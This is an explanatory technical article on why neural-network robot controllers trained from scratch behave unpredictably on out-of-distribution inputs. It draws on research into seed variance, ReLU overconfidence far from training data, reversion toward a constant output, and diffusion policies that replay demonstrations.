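# Why neural network robot controllers trained from scratch behave unpredictably on out-of-distribution inputs

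## Learned controllers and unfamiliar inputs

A robot controller is a function that turns a robot's observations into actions. Observations are sensor readings, such as camera images, joint angles and contact forces. Actions are motor commands, such as a steering angle or a torque at each joint. In many robots the controller is now a neural network, which the machine-learning literature usually calls a policy. Engineers fit the network to data from a limited set of situations rather than writing its rules by hand. Inputs from any other situation are called out-of-distribution (OOD). The network still outputs an action for these inputs, but its training has not determined which one. That action can be wrong and hard to predict, and the network may give no sign of uncertainty.

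The controller works in a loop. Sensors measure the robot and its surroundings, the network computes an action, the motors carry it out, and the sensors then measure a scene that the action has changed. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned robot systems, centers its whole account on this cycle. A controller differs in this way from an image classifier, whose answer about one photograph has no effect on the next.

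### How a network becomes a controller

The simplest neural networks consist of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, writes the action that the network outputs for observation $s$ as $\mu(s,\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the full set of weights and constants, chosen during training.

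Behaviour cloning chooses it by imitation. A person steers the robot through the task with a joystick or keyboard, while a computer records the observation and the person's action at every step. The engineers cut these recordings into $M$ separate pairs $(s_j, a_j)$, shuffle them, and set the weights to random starting values. An optimisation program then lowers the average squared difference between the network's actions and the demonstrator's:

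$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\lVert a_j-\mu(s_j,\theta)\rVert^2$$

The training algorithm takes a small batch of pairs, calculates which small change in the weights would reduce the error on that batch, makes the change, and repeats this many thousands of times. The error is summed only over recorded observations. Two sets of weights that produce the same actions on all the recordings therefore have the same error, even if their actions differ widely on other inputs.

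Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrated actions. The robot, often a simulated one, tries things out, and a program scores each step with a numerical reward $r_t$. Training adjusts the weights to raise the expected total

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}r_t\right]$$

over an attempt of $T$ steps, where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. When the controller gathers its own experience in this way, the data include the aftermath of its mistakes, which a skilled demonstrator's recordings mostly lack. The coverage still ends where the simulator or the trial programme ends. The reward has gaps too: as Gao and colleagues point out, a program can compute the distance to an object from known positions, but whether a cup is clean takes other evidence, and a reward protects only what it measures.

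### Training from scratch and pretraining

A controller trained from scratch starts from random weights and learns only from data for its task. A pretrained controller starts from weights already trained on other data, such as web images, text or other robot tasks. Engineers then use it as it is or adapt it to the new task.

The cleanest comparisons change only the starting weights. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026) describes such a comparison for robot arms that sort LEGO bricks or unscrew bottle caps. For each task, the researchers trained one controller from scratch, one from weights pretrained on 3,500 hours of public robot data, and one from weights pretrained on 7,000 hours. *H-Zero* (2025) makes the same kind of comparison for humanoid walking, with pretraining on other robot bodies. Many systems fall between training from scratch and full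 pretraining. Google's RT-1 controller learned its actions from robot recordings but took its image and language components from pretrained models. Gao and colleagues therefore ask that comparisons distinguish the initial weights from the robot data used afterward.

Pretraining also affects which inputs count as unfamiliar. An engineer can in principle list everything that shaped a controller trained from scratch. But a model pretrained on web images may already have processed thousands of pictures of an object that appears in none of the robot's demonstrations.

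### Training distribution and distribution shift

The training distribution is the range and frequency of situations from which the training data come. *VG-Steer* (2026) gives a concrete example, in which a robot arm had to put cables in a bag. The 28 demonstrations included 110 positions where the gripper closed near the table. These positions clustered around one cell of a four-by-four grid, with standard deviations of 6.2 cm and 5.6 cm in the two directions. A cable 30 cm from the centre of the cluster would be about five standard deviations away, where the demonstrations provide almost no guidance.

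An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is unlike those the training distribution produces. Distribution shift is the broader term for any difference between training situations and those in use. A shift may change only how often familiar things occur, as when a pedestrian detector is used in a country with more pedestrians. In robotics, shifts can involve more than position and appearance. *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (2026) lists differences in observations, histories, task contexts, dynamics and rewards, and notes that a shift can change which actions are feasible.

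The most important distinction between kinds of input change is whether the right response to each input changes too. Statisticians use the term covariate shift for cases where the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, changes but the relation of output to input, $p(y\mid x)$, stays the same. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma et al., 2022) gives the example of a delivery drone that flies at night with a vision system trained on daytime images. The drone should still avoid trees, but they look different in the dark.

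In concept shift, the relation between inputs and correct outputs changes. As the same drone's actuators slowly wear out, a learned model of how the drone responds to commands becomes dangerously inaccurate. A controller fitted to the drone when it was new also becomes inaccurate, because the same observation now requires more thrust. The camera image may look normal even when the controller gives the wrong command. Sinha and colleagues note that methods for estimating a network's uncertainty on OOD inputs generally apply only to covariate shift, which leaves cases like the worn actuator largely uncovered.

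A controller can cause distribution shift through its own actions. In an example from Santana, a cloned controller that slightly misjudges a turn may steer into a dead end that no demonstrator entered. Its next errors then start from there, a problem known as compounding error. Similarly, a drone trained on slow, cautious flights shifts its own inputs when it flies aggressively. Even in ordinary use, the inputs from a single trip differ from the training mix, because a car's perception network trains on shuffled images from all kinds of weather, then processes images from only one kind for an hour.

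### No agreed test for an OOD input

Researchers do not agree on when an input is OOD, which makes all this harder to study. Sinha and colleagues state that no precise definition is generally accepted and that authors often leave theirs implicit. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for image classifiers, proposes a formal definition based on probability density, in which an input is OOD if it is extremely improbable under the reference distribution. It contrasts this with an earlier definition based on the model's performance, "test samples to which the model cannot generalize".

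Robotics studies mostly design their test for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs to suit the experiment. *VG-Steer* measures distance from the demonstrated cable positions, scaled by their spread. Less than 2 standard deviations counts as in-distribution, 2 to 4.5 as near-OOD, and anything beyond as far-OOD. The tested positions happened to leave gaps around both boundaries, so moving a boundary within its gap would not have changed the results, but other experiments cannot count on such gaps. *Adapting by Analogy* (2025) passes each camera observation through an encoder, a network that condenses an image into a list of numbers, and flags the observation if its similarity to the encoded training observations falls below a threshold. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) looks for anomalies in the encoding that the controller itself uses, on the grounds that these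 indicate failure better than anomalies in the raw image. A cable in a far corner under normal light could easily be classed as OOD by the distance test but not by a similarity test.

Tests on encodings can miss unfamiliar objects. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a network has no reason to encode features it did not need in training, so its encoding of a new kind of object can be very close to those of familiar ones. They trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs by their distance from the training data in the network's features. The detector scored 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their experiments used classifiers, but the argument should hold at least as well for an encoder trained on one robot task, which needs to make even fewer distinctions.

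Sinha and colleagues distinguish two views of the problem, which underlie these rival tests. On the first view, data are OOD when the test distribution $P_{\text{test}}$ differs from the training distribution $P_{\text{train}}$. This suits questions about averages, such as how much a controller's success rate drops when it moves from the laboratory to people's kitchens. The second view is about where a particular trained model is competent. Sinha and colleagues call this functional uncertainty, and it concerns individual outputs.

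A model's area of competence does not always match its training distribution. A model can fail on a rare input even when $P_{\text{test}}$ and $P_{\text{train}}$ are identical, because the finite training set held too few such cases. It can also handle inputs that are clearly outside its training distribution. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* observes that recent imitation-trained controllers often get through brief and mild OOD episodes, but that several OOD observations in a row are likely to lead to errors from which they cannot recover. Competence also depends on what the output is used for. A drone that fails to detect a distant bird of an unknown species has made a mistake with little consequence, but it will crash if it fails to detect a nearby tree. The competence view is therefore more relevant to a safety engineer, but it is harder to apply because nobody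 can determine a model's area of competence from its training data.

### Three meanings of "unpredictable"

Writers call learned controllers unpredictable on OOD inputs in at least three senses, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

A controller can be unpredictable in the sense that its designer cannot foresee its output, even when no chance is involved. Many controllers always return the same action for the same input, so anyone who has the network and the input can run it and find out what it does. (Some newer designs generate each action from random noise, as Gao and colleagues explain.) But the designer has not thought of the input, and ordinary testing gives little help with it. Engineers usually test a network on held-out data, which are examples from the same source as the training data that they kept back from training. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for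 Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a good score on this test as a guarantee about average performance on future data from the training distribution. The guarantee does not cover any single input or data from another distribution.

Unpredictability can also mean that networks trained the same way behave differently, which is the main finding of D'Amour and colleagues. They repeated the same training with different random seeds, the numbers that fix arbitrary choices such as the starting weights, and obtained networks that did equally well on held-out data. The networks diverged on stress tests, which use altered or specially selected inputs. A mismatch between training and use should, on its own, give all the networks the same defect. The differences between them mean that the training data did not determine how they would behave on these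 inputs, so the arbitrary choice of seed did. The study covered computer vision, medicine and language processing, but not robots.

Robot controllers can also behave differently depending on the training seed. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), some seeds of a peg-insertion controller learned to turn the peg by dropping it above the hole and catching it again. This worked in simulation but needed precise timing and tended to fail on the real gripper. The researchers therefore trained several seeds and kept the one that succeeded most often when they added noise to its actions. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) compares four copies of SmolVLA, a vision-language-action model (a controller built on a pretrained vision and language model), trained on the same 200 demonstrations. The copies got the arm moving in 2,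 3, 6 and 10 of ten complete runs of the task, although their errors on held-out actions differed by only about 1%. For ACT, an imitation-learning design that does not build on a pretrained vision and language model, the differences between seeds were no larger than chance would produce. These figures are rough, with only ten runs per copy, but they don't support the idea that only controllers trained from scratch vary in this way.

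The remaining sense is that the controller doesn't indicate how uncertain its action is. A network trained with the squared-error formula above outputs only an action, so its output can't indicate uncertainty. Other designs output a mean action and a standard deviation, but the standard deviation is sometimes a constant that the engineer sets, and otherwise the network learns it from the same training data as the mean. Classifiers output probabilities, but these are often high for wrong answers on OOD inputs, which is called overconfidence.

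The same controller can be unpredictable in one sense and predictable in another. Suppose a drone climbs whenever its camera image is dark, and every retrained copy does the same. After one night flight, its designers can foresee this behaviour, even though the drone gives no warning before it climbs.

### Missing data, hidden facts and wrong estimates

Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that more data could remove. It differs from variety in the data itself. If some demonstrators grasp a cup by the handle and others by the rim, a controller may split its predictions between the two even with plenty of examples. One common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several networks in the same way and measure how much their outputs disagree. ThriftyDAgger, a training method that Gao and colleagues describe, uses this disagreement to decide when a robot should ask a person for help.

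Collecting more examples of the same kind does not solve partial observability, in which current observations do not reveal everything the right action depends on. For example, a camera image may show a cup's shape but leave its mass, friction and contact with the gripper uncertain. Giving the network a memory of recent observations helps when they contain the missing information, such as when a small push has shown how heavy the cup is.

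Perception error is the difference between the true state of the world and the state the robot infers from its sensors. It can cause a controller to act wrongly even when the controller would have acted correctly given the true state. For example, a gripper may close on empty air because the robot's estimate of the cup's position was out of date. The missed grasp alone does not identify the cause, because an unsuitable grip or a late movement would look much the same.

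Several kinds of evidence bear on these matters, and each has limits. A proof holds for every system that meets its assumptions, but cannot show that a given robot meets them. Laboratory tests of a network alone can establish what it outputs for chosen inputs, but not where those outputs would take a robot. Simulation allows thousands of runs with one condition changed at a time, within the limits of the simulated physics. Trials on physical robots remove that limit but usually involve few runs. Trials of warning systems can measure how many failures an alarm catches and how often it sounds falsely, though only for the failures that the experimenters provoked. Investigations of deployed machines can establish that a failure happened in real use and sometimes why, but a collection of accidents cannot by itself give a failure rate.

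## Proofs and measurements on the network alone

Suppose a wheeled robot has to follow a painted line. A sensor measures its distance $x$ from the line in centimetres, and a neural network turns this into a sideways velocity $u$. In all the recordings $x$ lay between −1 and 1, and the demonstrator always steered back with $u=-x$. Two small networks reproduce the recordings exactly:

$$u_A(x)=\max(0,-x)-\max(0,x)$$

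$$u_B(x)=\max(0,-x)-\max(0,x)+3\max(0,x-1)$$

The function $\max(0,z)$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, one of the most common non-linear functions in neural networks. It leaves positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones with zero. The last unit of network B outputs zero at every recorded distance, so it has no effect on the training error. If the robot starts 3 cm from the line, network A outputs −3 and steers back toward the line, while network B outputs +3 and steers away at the same speed.

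Replacing the factor 3 with $c$ would make the second network's output at $x=3$ equal to $-3+2c$, which can be any number. Neither more recordings between −1 and 1 nor a test on held-out data from that interval would narrow this down. A recording at $x=3$ would determine the output there but not at $x=10$.

D'Amour and colleagues call training that leaves such a choice open "underspecified", and compare it to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than equations. A robot controller's unknowns are its weights. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that one popular design typically has over 100 million weights, which engineers fit to 50 to 200 demonstrations.

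### What the starting weights contribute

Training nevertheless returns one particular network, and which one depends partly on gradient descent, the procedure of repeated small weight changes that lower the error. For example, a model with two weights outputs $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and its one training example has the input $(1,1)$ and the target 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit this example. Because the two inputs are equal, each step of gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, so $w_1-w_2$ keeps its starting value. From the starting weights $(0,0)$ training ends at $(1,1)$, and from $(3,0)$ it ends at $(2.5,-0.5)$. On the new input $(1,-1)$ the model outputs $w_1-w_2$, which depends only on the starting weights and is 0 after the first training run and 3 after the second.

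In linear models, gradient descent ends at the perfect fit closest to the starting weights. Jin and Montúfar (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*, derived a counterpart for wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Write $f(x,\theta_0)$ for the function that the network computes before training, when its weights are still random. For a network with a single input, training picks out approximately the function $g$ that fits the data and minimises

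$$\int \frac{1}{\zeta(x)}\bigl(g''(x)-f''(x,\theta_0)\bigr)^2\,dx$$

The second derivatives measure curvature, and $\zeta$ depends on the distribution from which the engineer draws the starting weights. So the trained network equals the randomly initialized one plus a correction that is as smooth as the data allow. The theorem assumes that a suitable straight line has first been subtracted from the targets. For networks with one input, it covers only the range between the smallest and largest training inputs. The version for several inputs covers any bounded region, including parts with no data. For one common way of drawing the weights, the correction is a weighted sum of cubed distances to the training inputs plus a linear term. The correction depends on the task only through the training points.

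A formula for infinitely wide networks makes the leftover randomness easier to see. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, build on the result that such a network, trained to convergence on inputs $X$ with targets $Y$, computes

$$f_\infty(x)=f_0(x)+K(x,X)\,K(X,X)^{-1}\bigl(Y-f_0(X)\bigr)$$

Here $f_0$ is the random starting network, and $K$ measures how strongly a training step on one input changes the output for another. At a training input, the correction cancels $f_0$ exactly and leaves the target. At other inputs, the cancellation is generally incomplete, so the trained network's output still contains part of $f_0$. Because $f_0$ averages out to zero over many random starts, the average output of many retrained networks is predictable even when the output of a single network is not.

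Exact results for ordinary networks are much rarer. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) gives a complete description for ReLU networks with one or two hidden units, on high-dimensional data and under further conditions. The theory explains why starting weights matter, but it is far from predicting the output of a controller with thousands of units.

### How far retrained networks differ

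Experiments can measure the spread by repeating the training with new random seeds. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) reports six training runs of a speech recogniser adapted from a language model. On held-out recordings from the training source, the six word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a collection from a different source, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and a seed's error rate on the training source did not predict its error rate on Common Voice. Some of the wider spread is due to harder recordings. Relative to the average error rate, the spread was 1.1% on easy recordings from the training source, 4.7% on hard ones and 18.6% on Common Voice.

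Networks trained from different seeds can also differ greatly close to familiar inputs. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measures the share of test inputs around which a program can prove that no small change alters the network's answer. Across ten seeds, this share had a standard deviation of 28.8%, with a gap of 83% between the best and worst networks. The paper also cites a study of 50 ImageNet classifiers whose ordinary accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1%. The two figures come from different networks, so their ratio means little, but an engineer who checks only accuracy would see almost none of the variation in robustness.

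The closest of these experiments to robotics simulated a robot pushing a T-shaped block into position. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) compares five training runs of a standard network with five of a network whose structure guarantees that rotating the input rotates the output. Each run had its own data seed and training seed. On block orientations absent from training, the standard networks' error in the block's angle rose by 4.5, 7.1, 10.3, 10.7 and 15.2 degrees. The change in the constrained networks' error ranged from a 0.3-degree rise to a 3.8-degree fall.

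All five standard networks got worse, so an engineer could have predicted the direction of the change from a single run, but not its size, which varied more than threefold. The constrained networks show that a network's structure can restrict behavior that the training data leave open. To build in such a constraint, the engineer must know in advance which shift to expect and how the output should change with it. This is possible for rotations but hard for, say, an unfamiliar kind of obstacle. The networks also worked inside a planner that searched for good pushes, so the results depend on the planner as well as the network.

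### Why confidence can grow far from the data

Every ReLU network, however large, is piecewise linear, like those in the line-following example. Its input space divides into regions with flat boundaries, and within each region it computes a linear function plus a constant. For any given input, units with a positive sum pass it on unchanged, and the rest output zero. Until a change in the input switches some unit on or off, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, so it reduces to a single expression $f(x)=Vx+a$. The number of on-off patterns is finite, so the number of regions is too, and the outermost ones extend to infinity. Network B, for example, has a slope of −1 up to $x=1$ and a slope of 2 for all larger $x$.

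Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, worked out what this implies for a classifier. A classifier computes a score $f_k(x)$ for each of $K$ classes and turns the scores into confidences with the softmax formula:

$$p_k(x)=\frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{r=1}^{K}e^{f_r(x)}}$$

Their Theorem 3.1 assumes that no region has two classes with identical rows in $V$, meaning classes whose scores always change by the same amount within that region. Under this assumption, for almost every input $x$ and every $\epsilon>0$, there is a factor $\alpha$ and a class $k$ such that the classifier's confidence in $k$ at the scaled-up input $\alpha x$ is at least $1-\epsilon$. As $\alpha$ grows, the confidence tends to 1.

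The proof follows a ray from the origin through $x$. Each region is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points, so a ray that leaves a region cannot re-enter it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray eventually stays in one. In that region the scores have the form $\alpha\,v_k\cdot x+a_k$. As $\alpha$ grows, the constants $a_k$ become negligible and the gap between the highest score and the others grows in proportion to $\alpha$, so the softmax confidence approaches 1. The word "almost" excludes the rare directions in which two classes tie for the highest score.

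With two classes and a score difference of $2x$, the confidence in the leading class is $1/(1+e^{-2x})$, which is 0.88 at $x=1$ and 0.99995 at $x=5$. If the training data ended at $x=1$, the classifier would be much more confident at $x=5$, outside that data, than at its edge. A common correction called temperature scaling divides all scores by a constant fitted on in-distribution data. A constant of 10 only moves the point where confidence reaches 0.99995 from $x=5$ to $x=50$.

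Hein and colleagues contrast this with radial basis function networks, an older design. Their scores are sums of bumps centred on the training inputs $x_l$:

$$f_k(x)=\sum_{l}\alpha_{kl}\,e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x_l\rVert^2}$$

Every bump is close to zero far from all training inputs, so all classes have nearly equal scores and each confidence approaches $1/K$. The paper's second theorem gives a distance beyond which every confidence lies within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$. Suppose there are two classes, $\gamma=1$, and the bump weights of the two classes differ by 10 in total. Both confidences already lie between 0.49 and 0.51 at 2.5 units from the nearest training input. High confidence on remote inputs is therefore a property of the ReLU design that other classifiers need not share.

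Many controllers output a number instead of a class, and the same geometry makes that number grow in magnitude. At $x=30$, network A outputs −30 and network B outputs +57. Motor limits would cap these outputs, but the robot would still receive the largest command its motors allow, possibly in the wrong direction.

### Confidence on real images

The theorem relies on inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values have a fixed range, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1, so an image classifier may never receive an input large enough for the theorem to apply. Hein and colleagues point this out, and they also measured what happens within the range. They trained classifiers on four standard image collections and recorded each classifier's average confidence in its top class, both on test images from the same collection and on other inputs.

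| Training images | Familiar test images | Other image collections | Random noise | Noise altered to raise confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.991 | 0.492 to 0.821 | 0.463 | 1.000 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.980 | 0.722 to 0.732 | 0.720 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 (ten kinds of object) | 0.949 | 0.738 to 0.800 | 0.825 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-100 (a hundred kinds) | 0.751 | 0.531 to 0.592 | 0.614 | 1.000 |

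A ten-class classifier should have a confidence of about 0.1 when it has no basis for choosing a class. The CIFAR-10 classifier's average confidence was 0.800 on photographs of house numbers, none of which belongs to any of its ten classes. A confidence threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images also accepted 78% of the house numbers, so it is a poor safeguard against such inputs. Confidence did fall on most unrelated inputs, though, and for the digit classifier it fell far enough to detect random noise almost perfectly.

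Another of their tests relates the theorem to images with bounded pixel values. They multiplied random noise images by a growing factor until the classifier reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for the digit classifier and 8.1 for CIFAR-10. The scaled inputs were no longer valid images, so they forced every pixel back into the permitted range. Between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images, depending on the classifier, still produced a confidence above 95%. This shows that limiting pixel values does not rule out extreme confidence, although cameras would rarely record such high-contrast noise.

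### Remedies for far-away confidence

Hein and colleagues tried to reduce this overconfidence through training. Half of each training batch consisted of noise images, and the training penalised any confident answer on them. A stronger version first searched near each noise image for the variant with the highest confidence and trained on that. For CIFAR-10, the stronger version cut the average confidence on house numbers from 0.800 to 0.263, with no loss of accuracy on familiar images. On CIFAR-100 photographs, which look much more like the training images, confidence was still 0.764. Scaling up noise could also still produce 99.9% confidence, as one would expect from the theorem, which holds for any ReLU classifier however it was trained. The median scaling factor needed for CIFAR-10 rose from 8.1 to 45.3.

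Later remedies therefore change the network's structure. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, add an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. Its score is a positively weighted sum of the squares of the features used to compute the ordinary scores. If the features grow tenfold, the ordinary scores grow about tenfold and the extra score about a hundredfold, so the extra class eventually scores highest. The researchers proved this for almost every direction in a ReLU network, under a condition like the one in Hein's theorem. The proof covers only inputs far from the training data. To recognise unfamiliar images closer to that data, the method also trains the extra class on a separate collection of such images, but it has no guarantee of recognising them.

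Many recent networks contain a simpler safeguard, layer normalisation. For each input, it shifts and rescales the numbers in one layer so that their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 1. The next layer then receives numbers of ordinary size, however large the input. Rashid and colleagues note that this prevents confidence from getting arbitrarily close to 1 on inputs far from the training data. Batch normalisation does not prevent this, because it rescales with statistics from the training data, and a distant input can still be huge compared with those statistics.

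Ziomek and colleagues proved a related result for networks that output numbers. For infinitely wide networks without layer normalisation, some finite training sets make the average output over random initial weights grow without limit. One normalised layer anywhere in the network keeps that average bounded for every training set. They motivate the work with a robot arm whose network converts camera images into motor voltages and then meets brighter pixels than it met in training, but their experiments did not involve an arm. In small tests on curves, ordinary networks with 128 units per layer continued the trend at the edge of the data, while normalised ones levelled off. They also trained networks on small proteins and tested them on larger ones. The networks explained 0.50 of the variation with normalisation and 0.31 without, compared with 0.60 and 0.58 on small proteins.

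A bounded output can still be wrong, as Ziomek and colleagues say, and sometimes continuing the trend is right. For example, the line-following robot should probably steer back harder at 30 cm from the line than at 1 cm, or at least as hard. A network that levels off at the wrong value would be no better than one whose output keeps growing. Another approach is to build the desired behaviour into the controller. *Contractive Dynamical Imitation Policies for Efficient Out-of-Sample Recovery* (Abyaneh, Boroujeni and colleagues, 2024) uses a structure that makes a controller's runs converge after a disturbance, whatever weights training finds. As with the rotation-respecting network, the engineer must decide beforehand how the controller should behave away from the data.

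### Drift towards the best constant output

All this suggests that outputs on unfamiliar inputs are arbitrary or extreme. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a more orderly pattern for high-dimensional inputs such as images and text. As inputs became less like the training data, the outputs tended to move towards one fixed value. This value was often close to the best constant output, the single output that minimises the training loss when the network ignores its input. For $N$ training examples with targets $y_i$ and loss $\mathcal{L}$, it is

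$$f^*=\arg\min_{f}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}(f,y_i)$$

The value the network reverts to depends on the loss. For an ordinary classifier, it is the frequency of each class in the training data, and for squared error, it is the average target. A network that outputs a mean and a standard deviation would revert to the overall mean and a large standard deviation, so its output would indicate uncertainty.

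The study covered eight datasets, including small photographs with added corruption, ImageNet photographs compared with sketches and artistic renditions, product pictures of household objects compared with clip art, skin images from patients in another country, blurred faces, and shop reviews by new customers. To measure how unfamiliar each test set was, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell its examples from the training examples. Their OOD score is the average probability that this classifier gave to the right answer on the test set. It is 0.5 when the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 when the classifier separates them perfectly. They then measured the distance between the main network's outputs and the best constant output, over five training runs per dataset. The distance shrank as the OOD score rose, and this held across three loss functions and several network designs.

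The researchers acknowledge that the score can be high even when the main network would handle the test set well. This would happen if the test set consisted only of training images with one particular feature, because the simple classifier could recognise them easily.

Kang and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the networks. After training, each layer's weights respond mainly to the few directions in which the training features vary. Suppose a layer responds only to the first of two numbers. A familiar feature $(3,0)$ produces a response of 3, while an unfamiliar feature $(0.5,3)$ produces only 0.5, even though it is slightly longer as a vector. The signal from an unfamiliar input shrinks at each such layer, until the output depends mostly on the biases, the constants that each layer adds. When they set the features in a late layer to zero, leaving only the constants, the output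 closely matched the best constant output.

They supported part of this mechanism with proofs for a simplified type of deep ReLU network with two classes. Training tends to leave such networks with weights that respond to very few directions, so an input whose features lie outside those directions produces a small output. If the network has a single bias at the end, that bias is proportional to the sum of the labels, coded as +1 and −1, of the training examples closest to the decision boundary. The bias matches the best constant output only if those examples have the same mix of labels as the whole training set, which is not guaranteed.

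Outputs did not always move towards the constant as inputs became less familiar. When the researchers altered digit images to fool the classifier, the images became less familiar by the OOD score, yet the outputs moved away from the constant and the features grew. In a network trained to estimate age from faces, blurring the faces moved the estimates towards the constant, but adding scattered bright and dark pixels raised the estimates and moved them further from it. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. This case may matter more for robotics than the altered digits, because a faulty or badly lit camera can produce speckle without anyone intending harm.

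The drift can be useful if the constant is a cautious choice. In another experiment, the network could name the class of an image or abstain, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Naming a class is therefore worthwhile only if its chance of being right is above 80%. One network learned to predict the reward of each option under squared error. With ten equally common classes, its best constant output is $0.1\times1+0.9\times(-4)=-3.5$ for every class and 0 for abstaining. As the researchers added noise to the images, the predictions moved towards these values and the network abstained more often. For an ordinary classifier trained on the same images, the constant consists of the class frequencies, which don't favour abstaining, and it almost never abstained. On the four datasets compared, the two networks earned similar rewards on familiar images,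 and the reward predictor's advantage grew with the shift.

### Where the two results conflict

Hein's theorem and Kang's measurements can both hold for the same network. The theorem covers inputs multiplied by ever larger factors. Kang and colleagues changed the content of images, blurring them or replacing photographs with sketches, while the pixel values stayed in their normal range. A sketch can produce small features and an output close to the constant, but the same sketch with its pixel values multiplied by a thousand can produce an extreme output.

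Ziomek and colleagues explain mathematically how the two regimes can coexist. In very high dimensions, the quantity $K$ in the formula for wide networks is nearly constant until inputs become quite large, and most unfamiliar inputs could lie within this range. They add that their proof of unlimited growth uses training inputs that all point in broadly similar directions, whereas random high-dimensional inputs are usually almost at right angles. This second argument may not apply to camera images, because raw pixel values are never negative and two unprocessed images therefore always point at least partly the same way.

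The two groups disagree about ordinary images, which both tested. Their results agree on the usual direction, since Hein's classifiers were mostly less confident on unrelated pictures than on familiar ones. But a classifier whose confidence falls from 0.949 to 0.800 is still far from its best constant output, an even spread of 0.1 per class. Hein's CIFAR-10 classifier was also more confident on random noise than on any of the photographic collections, which is hard to reconcile with a steady drift toward that output. Averages over several datasets do not show how far one network will drift on one input, and Kang and colleagues say they cannot yet predict when the drift will occur.

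Whether reversion is full or partial also affects whether retrained networks agree. If every copy reverts fully to the average target, all copies give nearly the same output. Designers can calculate that output in advance, but ensemble alarms would lose the disagreement between copies that they rely on. If reversion is only partial, the output still depends on the seed, as the speech and block-pushing results suggest it often does. Engineers therefore have the most reason to expect arbitrary outputs after a moderate shift, or when an input is simple and unbounded, such as a velocity reading well above anything in training.

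### What a controller would fall back on

Under squared error, the best constant output of a controller trained by behaviour cloning is the average action in its $M$ recorded pairs:

$$a^*=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}a_j$$

Whether this action is safe depends on the robot and on what its action values represent. A drone's average thrust in gentle flight is roughly what it needs to hover, and hovering is often a reasonable response to a strange image. If a robot arm's actions are small changes in position, their average might be close to zero, and the arm would stop. If the actions were target positions instead, the same arm would move toward the middle of its usual workspace, even if something were in the way.

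For a car, the average action can be dangerous. Suppose the driver in the recordings braked fully in 5% of the frames and not at all in the rest. The average braking command is then 5% of full force, so a car that reverted to it in front of an unfamiliar obstacle would hardly slow down. Averaging can also combine safe actions into an unsafe one. If half the demonstrations pass a tree on the left and half on the right, the average steering command steers the car toward the tree. The abstention experiment suggests avoiding this problem by choosing the training targets and the loss so that the constant output the network reverts to is a safe action. For the car, this would require treating braking differently in the recordings and checking that the change did not make ordinary driving worse.

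Kang and colleagues did not test controllers and left imitation learning and reinforcement learning to future work. The formula covers only some designs. Gao and colleagues note that controllers with a single fixed output for each observation use regression losses such as squared error, while diffusion controllers have a different objective. A diffusion controller starts with random numbers and removes noise step by step until they form a sequence of actions. If it ignored its input, it would do best by reproducing the whole mix of demonstrated sequences, because their average may be a sequence that nobody demonstrated. Reinforcement learning usually has no recorded target actions to average.

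He et al. tested a diffusion controller on a physical robot arm. They trained it on 30 demonstrations of grasping a cup, each with the cup in a different position. Then they changed the lighting, added objects such as a hammer, and replaced the view from a fixed camera with a picture of a cat or a dog. To see whether the controller was copying, they compared each action sequence with the nearest and second-nearest demonstrations. Their score is 1 for an exact copy of the nearest demonstration and 0.5 for a path halfway between the two. It stayed close to 1 even with the unrelated pictures. On such inputs, the controller usually repeated one or two of the demonstrated sequences.

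The arm makes a smooth, practised movement, rather than an average or erratic one, but that movement may have nothing to do with where the cup is. Across seven altered scenes, the controller selected the demonstration that matched the cup's position in five and a wrong one in two. An observer could not distinguish the right selections from the wrong ones by the quality of the movement, and the controller gave no warning. Because there were only 30 demonstrations, its designers could list every movement it was likely to make on a strange input, but they would still have to run it to find out which one it would make.

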